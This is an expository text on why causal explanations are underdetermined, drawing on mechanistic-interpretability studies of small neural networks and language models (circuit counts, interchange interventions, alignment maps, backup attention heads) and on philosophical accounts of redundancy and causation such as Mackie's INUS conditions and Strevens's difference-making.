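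Intervention can therefore remove much of the ambiguity about which variables affect which, once researchers have chosen the variables and can control them separately. After one well-chosen experiment, the three graphs that fitted the same correlations no longer fit equally well. But two researchers who divide the same brain into different variables may each find a model that predicts the results of their own experiments. To tell whether the models describe rival mechanisms or the same one, they have to work out what each model predicts about the other researcher's interventions, which requires knowing which cells each variable stands for.

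## Does the ambiguity disappear when every part of a system can be inspected?

A neuroscientist who can't decide between two models of a brain can hope that better instruments will settle the matter. Researchers who study artificial neural networks already know the strength of every connection, can read or set the activity of any unit, and can repeat an experiment exactly. If ambiguity came only from a lack of access, they should always be able to tell which model of a network is correct.

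In one sense, a neural network whose every part can be inspected leaves no ambiguity. Its connection strengths, together with the rule by which each unit combines its inputs, form a complete and undisputed causal model. But like the transistor-by-transistor simulation of the games chip, this model reproduces the system's behavior without explaining how the system works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, want a shorter causal model that consists of an algorithm with a few steps and a statement of which units carry out each step. More than one such model may fit the evidence.

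### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues divide the field's methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what each unit in it computes. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the network for units whose activity corresponds to its steps.

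The first strategy judges a circuit by its circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit S and the whole network g give different outputs:

circuit error = 1 − (1/n) × Σ 1[S(x) = g(x)]

The sum runs over n inputs x, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A circuit with an error of 0 is called "perfect".

The second strategy uses interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which measures whether the algorithm and the network respond in the same way to tampering:

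1. Choose two inputs, a base b and a source s.
2. Run the algorithm on s and note the value of one of its inner variables.
3. Run the algorithm on b, but force that variable to the value it had with s.
4. Do the same in the network, by copying the activity of the matching units from the run on s into the run on b.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree.

With m possible inputs there are m² pairs, and the IIA is the fraction on which the outputs agree:

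IIA = (1/m²) × Σ 1[algorithm's output after the swap = network's output after the swap]

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. If the network's output matches the circuit's on 14 of them, the IIA is 0.875. The test can distinguish the two XOR circuits. Suppose the base input has A on and B off, the source input has both on, and the first inner variable is given its value from the source. In Circuit 1 that variable is "A or B", which is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays at 1. In Circuit 2 it is "A and not B", which changes from 1 to 0, so the output also changes from 1 to 0. No single unit could therefore pass the test perfectly for both circuits, although different units in the same network might each pass for one.

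### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list every circuit. For each perfect circuit, they also listed every reading of its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activity. They then asked four questions about uniqueness.

| Question | What they found |
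|---|---|
| Is there only one perfect circuit? | There are 85 |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | It has 535.8 on average, which makes 45,543 in total |
| Does only one algorithm have an IIA of 1? | Both of the two they tried do |
| Does an algorithm have only one location? | The two algorithms have 159 between them |

A "location" here specifies which units correspond to the algorithm's steps and which levels of activity count as 0 and as 1. Méloux and colleagues regard two explanations of the same behaviour, found by the same strategy, as incompatible if they posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different locations. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that a single extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an explanation.

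Many of the explanations are more alike than these totals suggest. For a second XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, Méloux and colleagues listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Some differ in the activity level that separates 0 from 1. One unit in the first layer is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. If activity above 0.321 counts as 1, the unit's value is 1 only when both inputs are off. Lowering the boundary to −0.003 makes the value 1 when only one input is on as well.

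Other interpretations differ only about combinations of signals that never occur. Suppose one unit is 1 when its two inputs are not both on, and another is 1 when neither is on. The second can't be 1 while the first is 0, because if neither input is on, they are not both on. A later unit that receives these two signals can therefore be read either as "first or second" or simply as "first", since the two readings disagree only about the impossible combination. An experimenter could test which reading is better by forcing the first-layer units into that combination. The 24 interpretations use only six sets of boundaries, and those that share a set differ only about such impossible combinations.

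Méloux and colleagues also tested 56 formulas for XOR on the second network, and four had perfect IIA. One is Circuit 1, (A or B) and not (A and B). Another, "not ((A and B) or neither)", fits the same units if we swap the labels 0 and 1. Like "AND" and "OR" for the electronic gate, these are two descriptions of one mechanism. The other two formulas add a logically superfluous step. Circuit 2 is not among the four, so interventions did eliminate the most obvious rival algorithm in this network. They did not determine where the steps take place, since the four formulas had 12 locations with perfect IIA in total.

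### More units, more tasks, more training

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks were more ambiguous, even though a larger network could do the whole job with a small part of itself and leave the rest idle. When they increased the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location for one algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true totals for circuits are higher, because the researchers counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

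When the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly after that. This supports Dennett's point that additional constraints leave fewer designs, and Harnad's that toy problems have the most solutions. But networks trained on several gates still had many explanations.

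Training mattered less. Networks trained to a very low error had slightly fewer matching algorithms, but no fewer locations for each. Adding random noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The noise had no significant effect on the number of matching algorithms. Networks trained without noise had an average of 2.7 matching algorithms, with 2.84 locations each. The two strategies count different things, so 107,000 and 2.7 aren't directly comparable, but the intervention test evidently leaves far fewer candidates.

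Exhaustive search is impossible in a large network, so Méloux and colleagues tried a partial one. They trained a network with two layers of 128 units, followed by much smaller layers, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models and that the problem may not carry over, but add that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scales has to show why.

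### When the translation does the work

So far, each step of an algorithm has corresponded to particular units. Real networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers now look for patterns of activity across a whole layer. They use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that translates the layer's activity into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates between two runs, translate back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation. φ is usually linear, which in practice means it rotates or reflects the space of possible activity without bending it.

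The theory behind IIA, known as causal abstraction, does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves a task has a perfect alignment with every network that solves it, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
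- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

This is roughly because, if a layer keeps all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated φ can compute any variable the algorithm needs from the layer's activity and give it its own coordinate. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can translate the swapped coordinates into a layer state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, since some such state exists. In the debate about mental imagery, Anderson used the same device to argue that a rival format could match any behaviour if its processes were allowed to translate back and forth. Here the experimenter supplies the translation, which can do the computing that the experimenter attributes to the network.

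Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, with the vectors either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, a natural algorithm for the task fitted the first layers of a trained network well and the third much less well, which suggests that the network carries out the algorithm's steps in its early layers. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent location of the steps had depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps achieved an IIA above 80% even on untrained networks with random connection strengths.

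In a second task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tried it on Pythia, a family of language models made for research. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with random-weight versions of every model they tested.

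This is strong evidence that a high IIA by itself doesn't show that a network uses the algorithm. However, two results from the same study show that an alignment is not always so easy to find. An algorithm that starts by copying the first vector had an IIA of only about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear maps were not powerful enough. The map for the name task also failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases. Testing on new cases is therefore an obvious way to distinguish a discovery from a map that has memorised the answers.

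The theorem doesn't apply when φ is restricted to linear maps, and in the language task linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only after full training, when the model had become good at the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always, so researchers who use only linear maps may miss a real mechanism. If they allow any map, they will find mechanisms everywhere. Even linear maps may add something the network lacks, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity and recommend deciding case by case.

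### Three explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Researchers have also disagreed about the algorithm in networks they trained themselves. The networks learn to combine two elements of a group, a mathematical structure such as the set of all 120 shuffles of five cards. Doing one shuffle and then another always amounts to some single shuffle, and the network has to output that shuffle for each of the 14,400 ordered pairs.

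*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained such networks using representation theory, which represents group elements as matrices. Each shuffle has a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To score a candidate answer, the algorithm multiplies this product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. With the simplest matrices for five cards, the total is the number of cards that the candidate sends to the right place, which is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other. The paper reported signs of this algorithm in the networks' connection strengths and output scores, and checked the explanation by removing parts. The networks consistently learned the algorithm, but the matrices each network used and the order in which it learned them were arbitrary.

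*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, gave a different explanation of networks trained on permutations later in 2023. A smaller group divides a larger one into equal-sized sets called cosets. For example, the shuffles that move the top card to third place form a coset. Suppose the first shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the second moves the third card to second place. Together they move the top card to second place, which leaves 24 of the 120 candidates. Similar facts about the other cards narrow the answer down to one.

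In this example, the matrix score is the number of these coset tests that a candidate passes. An algorithm that multiplies matrices would therefore give every candidate the same score as one that counts coset memberships, which helps explain why researchers could see either in a network. The algorithms differ in their intermediate steps, which are matrix products in one and facts about coset membership in the other.

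In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues tested explanations of networks by trying to turn them into proofs. Running a network on all 14,400 input pairs establishes its accuracy, but a good explanation should make it possible to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. If the explanation omits something important, the proof has to assume the worst case for the unexplained part, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. Wu and colleagues found that the networks have an approximate symmetry, in which applying a further shuffle to one input rearranges the output scores in a corresponding way. If the symmetry were perfect, what holds for one pair would hold for all of them, so a proof would only have to bound the departures from it.

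Their account gave useful guarantees for many of the networks, though not all, while they could get none from the earlier explanations alone, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it combined ideas from both earlier accounts, so it settled the dispute mostly by showing that each was partly right. A proof of this kind also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since a different one might support an equally good guarantee.

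### Comparison with networks that know nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 points and accept any result that has at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass even if none of them responds to the photographs.

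*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should therefore state its uncertainty and compare it with what the same method finds in a system known to lack the mechanism. The simplest such system is the same network with random connection strengths. If B random networks are put through the analysis, the p-value is:

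p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, none of which does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers used to read a piece of information from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the codes for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The final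 layers of a Pythia model did clearly better than random ones, which suggests that training had added information about geography.

A test of this kind can expose a false discovery, but it can't choose between two explanations that both beat the random networks. For that, the paper defines an interpretability task by three choices: the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations allowed, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is its average error:

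L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest score, not counting differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

A tiny network shows why it matters which questions we ask. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is "A or B". If we ask only what the output is for each input, a circuit with A alone, B alone, or both gives the right answer every time. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two, and because A and B are interchangeable, no impartial rule can choose between them. But if we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with B alone outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone, so only the circuit with both units is left.

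Adding questions cannot increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations, and which routes can replace one another may depend on the input. When several explanations remain tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of only the one the method happened to find.

Some researchers would reply that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will correct. The paper argues that many of the proposed corrections, such as limiting the complexity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. This seems right about false discoveries, but the tiny network needed a better experiment rather than better statistics. Others judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control a network, but a claim of usefulness also needs a baseline for comparison.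 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports further calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims and proposes a common framework for evaluating them.

### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that handles new cases has learned some structure, and that there is a unique ideal account of its behaviour in terms of that structure, which they call its "ur-explanation". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states also match the network's activity, layer by layer.

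This is a better standard than circuit error, which ignores what happens between input and output. But comparing an algorithm's states with a layer's activity requires a map between them, and Sutter and colleagues showed that almost anything matches if the map is unrestricted. The standard is therefore only as strict as the limits on the map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the ur-explanation by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. This argument may be a reason to think a successful explanation is roughly true, but two explanations can both be roughly true, as the accounts of the shuffling networks were.

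*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that anyone who wants to find the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, though it does not reject the idea that there is one. Interventions on the second XOR network came close to providing that evidence, since all four surviving formulas amount to "one or the other, but not both". Nobody can list all the candidate algorithms for a language model, let alone test them.

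## When is an explanation, or part of one, redundant?

Four formulas passed the intervention test on Méloux and colleagues' second XOR network, but two had an idle step and the other two described the same mechanism, so they were not four rival explanations. Counting the explanations that fit a body of data requires first discarding idle steps and duplicate descriptions. But a real part of the system may also seem to do nothing because it is a backup that can take over when another part fails, and discarding it would be a mistake.

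### Hexed salt

In 1965, the philosopher Henry Kyburg gave a well-known example of an explanation with an idle part. A sample of table salt dissolves in water. Someone explains that it had a dissolving spell cast on it, and that all table salt with such a spell on it dissolves in water. Both premises can be true, and they imply that the salt will dissolve, but the spell makes no difference.

This was awkward for Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, the leading account of explanation at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel treated an explanation as a valid argument with true premises, including at least one law of nature that the argument needs. If the generalisation about hexed salt counts as a law, the argument meets these conditions. It also has no unnecessary premise, because a law about hexed salt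 implies nothing about this sample unless we add that someone hexed it. We recognise the spell as redundant only because we know, from outside the argument, that ordinary salt dissolves too.

*Statistical Explanation* (Salmon, 1971) bases its account on relevance instead of high probability. A fact is statistically relevant to an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability. Salt is equally likely to dissolve with or without a spell, so the spell is irrelevant even if the salt is certain to dissolve. Salmon's own example was the explanation that a man avoided pregnancy because he regularly took his wife's birth-control pills.

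### Causes as parts of sufficient conditions

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) analysed ordinary claims about causes using the idea of an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was sufficient for the fire together with inflammable material nearby and the absence of an efficient, suitably placed sprinkler, and those two would not have been sufficient without it. The experts don't mean that the short circuit was sufficient by itself, since the fire also depended on the other two. Nor do they mean that it was necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one.

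More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. In the example, A is the short circuit, X is the presence of inflammable material without a sprinkler, and Y covers every other way the fire could have started.

A sufficient condition is minimal if removing any part would make it insufficient. Being hexed, being salt and being in water are together sufficient for dissolving, but so are the last two alone, so the hex is redundant. Mackie called the remaining parts nonredundant rather than strictly indispensable, because something else might have had the same effect. For instance, a short circuit can be the cause of a fire even if a dropped match could have ignited the same material. Likewise, a part of a mechanism can be replaceable without being redundant in the explanation.

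Mackie's test excludes the spell but does not exclude some other spurious causes. Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, imagine a city that has power if its wind farm is operational and the wind is blowing, or if its nuclear plant is operational. An alarm sounds whenever either plant is not operational. The alarm is silent only if the nuclear plant is operational, so silence is sufficient for power. Silence also has no parts to remove, so it passes Mackie's test for a cause, although the alarm has no effect on the electricity supply.

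Baumgartner and Falk propose that regularities can represent causes only if every component is indispensable for accounting for how the factors behave. This means removing redundancy at three levels:

1. **Within a sufficient condition.** "The wind farm is operational, it is windy and the alarm is sounding" is sufficient for power, but it is still sufficient without the alarm.
2. **Among sufficient conditions.** Three conditions are now left: a working wind farm with wind, a working nuclear plant, and a silent alarm. The first two cover every case in which the city has power, so the silent alarm can go.
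3. **Among whole regularities.** The nuclear plant is operational exactly when the alarm is silent, or when the city has power although the wind farm is not operational. This statement has no idle parts, but it presents the plant as an effect of the alarm and the power supply. It follows logically from the regularities for power and for the alarm, so it can go as well.

Earlier theories in Mackie's tradition left out the third level. When Baumgartner and Falk generated causal structures at random, about 35% of them produced spurious regularities of this kind.

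Each factor that survives the first two steps makes a difference in at least one pair of cases. For example, on two windy days with the nuclear plant shut down, the city has power only on the day the wind farm is operational. No other power source is present on either day, so only the wind farm can account for the difference.

Whether a regularity is redundant depends on which factors someone has measured. If nobody records the wind, nobody can say exactly when the city has power. The backward regularity about the nuclear plant then no longer follows from anything else, so it is not redundant. Baumgartner and Falk propose to keep adding factors and see which regularities remain indispensable. Philosophers are still proposing stricter conditions. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, describes a family of theories that add further non-redundancy requirements to Mackie's,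 and *Causal Minimality in the Boolean Approach to Causal Inference* argues for an even stronger requirement.

### Leaving a cause out and taking it away

A backup cause seems to make the actual cause redundant. In an example from *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007), a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while the sultan's mother stands ready to throw another if he fails. She would certainly have hit the jar, so it would have broken even without the prince's throw. This suggests that his throw made no difference.

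Mackie concluded that an act with a backup of this kind is not a cause of the outcome. Strevens argues that Mackie's own test correctly counts it as a cause. The prince threw the ball in a certain way, nothing interfered with it, and the jar was in its path. Together with the laws of physics, these conditions entail that the jar broke, and without the throw they don't. If we added the mother's readiness to the list, the throw would become redundant. But a cause only has to be nonredundant in one set of true and sufficient conditions, and we can choose a set that leaves the mother out.

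Removing a condition in Strevens's sense means no longer assuming anything about it, which is different from supposing that it was false. If we remove gravity from the list, we leave its strength open, so the ball might crash to the ground before it reaches the jar. An experimenter who destroys part of a brain, by contrast, finds out what happens when the part is absent. If a backup takes over, she will see no effect, but the part may still have been essential to explaining what the intact brain did.

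Strevens later developed a general account of explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes. We start with premises that describe all the physical influences on an event, then delete or weaken each one as far as we can while the premises still entail the event in a way that mirrors its causes. The premises that remain describe what made a difference to the event. For example, the exact mass of a rock affects how a window shatters, but usually not whether it does, so an explanation of why it shattered needs only a range of masses.

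The procedure needs limits. "A rock or a sonic boom struck the window" is weaker than "a rock struck the window" and still entails that the window shattered, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens excludes it by requiring the processes that an explanation groups together to be neighbours in fundamental physical terms. Backups are a problem here too. Suppose Billy's rock breaks a bottle that Suzy's would have broken if his had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raises the worry that we could delete Billy's throw, keep Suzy's, and still derive the shattering. An obvious reply is that this derivation would not mirror what happened, but Strevens leaves the idea of mirroring largely to intuition.

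Philosophers also disagree about how much detail an explanation of a mechanism should leave out. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, but not the molecular mechanisms behind it. Carl Craver regards the model as only a sketch of a mechanism, while his critics reply that omitting detail can sometimes improve an explanation. Both sides can be right, because whether a part is redundant depends on what we are trying to explain. The molecules are redundant if we want to know how the channels' behaviour produces an impulse, but not if we want to know why a mutation changes that behaviour.

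### Paying for parameters

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed one of the best-known penalties for extra parameters, now called the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. Lower scores are better. A model with 3 parameters and a log-likelihood, ln L, of −100 scores 6 + 200 = 206. A model with 6 parameters and a log-likelihood of −99 scores 12 + 198 = 210. The second model fits slightly better, but not by enough to justify three more parameters.

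The score estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source, compared with other models. In a large sample, a parameter that represents nothing real raises the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average, because it fits some of the noise, and lowers the log-likelihood of an equally large set of new data by about the same amount. The penalty corrects for both effects. Three useless parameters would raise the log-likelihood by about 1.5, so the improvement of 1 in the example is not evidence of a real process.

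But a model's lower score doesn't show that the parts it omits are absent from the system. Suppose that adding a weak but real process to a model takes three parameters and improves the log-likelihood by an average of 1 for every 100 trials. After 100 trials, the model that includes the process will usually have the worse score. After 1,000 trials, the improvement will be about 10, which easily outweighs the penalty of 3 for the extra parameters.

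AIC also cannot distinguish between models that have the same number of parameters and always fit equally well. The linear models X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z with normally distributed noise will have the same score however many observations we collect, and only an intervention can distinguish them.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity is relevant only when something about the particular problem makes it so, and is not a sign of truth in general. In some problems it is relevant because of the link between the number of adjustable parameters and predictive accuracy, which the Akaike information criterion (AIC) relies on. In others, the simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable than the more complex one does.

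For example, suppose a stroke leaves someone unable to do either of two tasks. One model has both tasks depend on a single process, and the other has them depend on two separate processes. If a stroke has a 10% chance of damaging any given process, the single-process model gives a 10% chance of losing both abilities. If strokes damage the two processes independently, the two-process model gives only a 1% chance, so the loss of both favours the simpler model by ten to one. But this advantage depends on the assumption of independence. If the two processes are neighbours in the brain, and a stroke that damages one has a 90% chance of damaging the other, the two-process model gives a 9% chance, almost the same as the simpler model.

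### When are two explanations the same?

Two models may have no idle parts and still be the same explanation in different terms. Whether they are depends on a standard of sameness. Suppose that four boxes all compute XOR:

- Box 1 contains Circuit 1, (A or B) and not (A and B), built from transistors.
- Box 2 contains Circuit 1, built from mechanical relays.
- Box 3 contains Circuit 2, (A and not B) or (B and not A), built from transistors.
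- Box 4 contains Circuit 2, built from transistors, and a memory cell that records the last output but affects nothing else.

| Standard | What has to match | Boxes that count as the same | Number of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | The output for every input | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| State structure | The internal states and the moves between them | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Steps | The operations that lead from input to output, and any others | 1 and 2 | 3 |
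| Physical parts | The components | None | 4 |

The third standard is close to Pylyshyn's strong equivalence. It is usually the right one for causal models of cognition, because the first two would hide the real disagreement between Circuits 1 and 2. Boxes 1 and 2 respond to tampering in the same way unless the tampering affects their materials, as a strong magnet might.

Multiple realizability is the possibility that different physical systems could have the same mental states. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare it to chess, which people can play on a board, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. A pawn is a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves, whatever it is made of. McGrath and Russin reject the inference, drawn by some philosophers and psychologists, that anyone studying the mind can therefore ignore the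 brain. Someone working out the rules of chess by watching a game could learn from the size and shape of the pieces, since a front row of identical pieces suggests that they all move alike. Physical details may therefore help us decide which explanation is true, even when a difference in those details would not itself make two explanations rivals.

McGrath and Russin also point out that people use "implementation" in a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, a system implements a theory only if its physical states match every change of state that the theory specifies in advance. The rules of chess are complete enough for this, and any departure from them makes a different game. Most psychological theories are less complete. For example, a theory of executive function, the control of one's own thoughts and actions, leaves many steps open, so two neural networks could both implement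 it loosely while working differently. Whether the two networks count as one explanation or two depends on how much the theory specifies.

### The smallest machine

The strongest argument for choosing the smallest model comes from computer science. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state, and it accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. If we know whether such a machine accepts each possible string, then only one machine with the fewest states matches that behavior, apart from how its states are named.

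The proof depends on what information the machine has to store. We call two strings equivalent if, whenever we add the same symbols to the end of both, the machine either accepts both or rejects both.

1. Strings that are not equivalent must lead to different states. If they led to the same state, the machine would treat them alike from then on.
2. Any machine with this behaviour therefore needs at least one state for each class of equivalent strings.
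3. One state per class is enough, because adding the same symbol to two equivalent strings gives two more equivalent strings.
4. The classes also determine which state follows which, so two smallest machines can differ only in the names of their states.

For example, a machine that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s has to track only whether the number so far is odd or even, so the smallest such machine has two states. Another machine might count the 1s as 0, 1, 2, 3 and then return to 0, and accept if it ends on 1 or 3. It has four states, but we can merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 to get the two-state machine without changing any answer.

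This model is attractive for cognitive science because researchers who knew the complete behaviour could keep merging states until they all arrived at the same machine. But they never have the complete behaviour, as Moore's experiments showed, and incomplete data may fit several smallest machines. Suppose we know only that a machine rejects the empty string and accepts "1". It may accept only strings with an odd number of 1s, or any string with at least one. Both machines need just two states, but the first rejects "11" and the second accepts it.

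The theorem also concerns states, not the parts that produce them. Circuits 1 and 2 have the same state table, so minimising it can't show which of them is in a box. Other kinds of description, such as logical formulas, may have several minimal versions for the same behaviour, even when we know all of that behaviour.

Most importantly, a reverse engineer wants to know which machine actually produces the behaviour, but the theorem identifies only the smallest one that could. If a box contains the four-state counter, the two-state model will predict every output correctly and still be wrong about what is inside.

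### Backup in brains

Neither evolution nor training has to produce the smallest possible mechanism. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so there is some selection pressure against parts that do nothing. But a spare pathway can keep an animal alive after an injury, and a pathway that evolved for one purpose may also be able to serve another.

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used the term "degeneracy" for cases where structurally different parts can perform the same function. In the genetic code, for instance, several different three-letter sequences specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally distinguished degeneracy from redundancy in the engineer's sense, where identical parts perform the same function, as spare components do. Degenerate parts may do the same thing in one situation and different things in another. Edelman and Gally found degeneracy at many levels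 of biology, and argued that natural selection requires it and inevitably produces it.

In a degenerate system, removing one part at a time does not reliably show which parts are redundant. If pathways P and Q are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing either one alone leaves the behaviour unchanged. An experimenter will then conclude that neither matters, although removing both would abolish the behaviour. A system of 10 parts allows 10 single removals, 45 removals of two parts, and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations in all.

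Rats shocked in a particular box later freeze when returned to it. Damage to the hippocampus soon after training can remove this memory, which shows that the intact brain relied on the hippocampus. Yet rats whose upper hippocampus is damaged before training can still learn to fear the box. Moriel Zelikowsky, Michael Fanselow and colleagues reported in 2013 that this learning depends on two areas of the prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic and infralimbic areas. The fact that rats can learn without the upper hippocampus therefore doesn't show that it plays no part in such learning in healthy rats. Studying only healthy rats, however, might never reveal that the prefrontal cortex can compensate.

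### Backup or counterweight?

Researchers can test combinations of parts much faster in a language model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. When the model must choose between two names, as in the sentence about Juana and Kristi, three heads known as name movers help raise the correct name's score. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the correct name's lead over the other, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

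Gong and colleagues prove that, while the main parts are working, a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a part that does nothing. Suppose Q is a backup for P, and R has no effect on anything. In the intact system, removing Q or R makes no difference. Once P is gone, removing Q matters but removing R still doesn't. Their method scores each head in this way:

score = size of the head's effect after the main parts are removed − size of its effect in the intact model

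This method separated the eight known backup heads from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage failed to expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model performs. The method also avoids searching the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of 144 heads, but only because researchers already know which main heads to remove.

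Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that such parts are dormant backups. A part that appears to compensate may instead be what they call a counterweight, which was already opposing the removed part. Suppose one component raises the correct answer's score by 2, and a second responds to it by lowering the score by 0.5, so the total is 1.5. If we remove the first component, the second stops lowering the score, and the total falls to 0. The loss is 1.5 instead of 2, which looks like repair even though nothing has taken over the first component's role.

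To test this, they varied a component's signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used a scale λ on which 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. They found that the contribution E of a later component is approximately a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the later component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. For a counterweight, γ is negative. A dormant backup would instead stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough, then switch on. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

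Gong and colleagues have evidence that the heads they found respond in a way that protects the answer. When they removed the name movers but froze the heads they had found at their normal output, the model performed much worse. However, freezing heads that counteract the name movers would have the same effect, because those heads would go on opposing a signal that was no longer there. The straight lines are better evidence on this point, though they show only that the response is smooth between the normal signal and its opposite.

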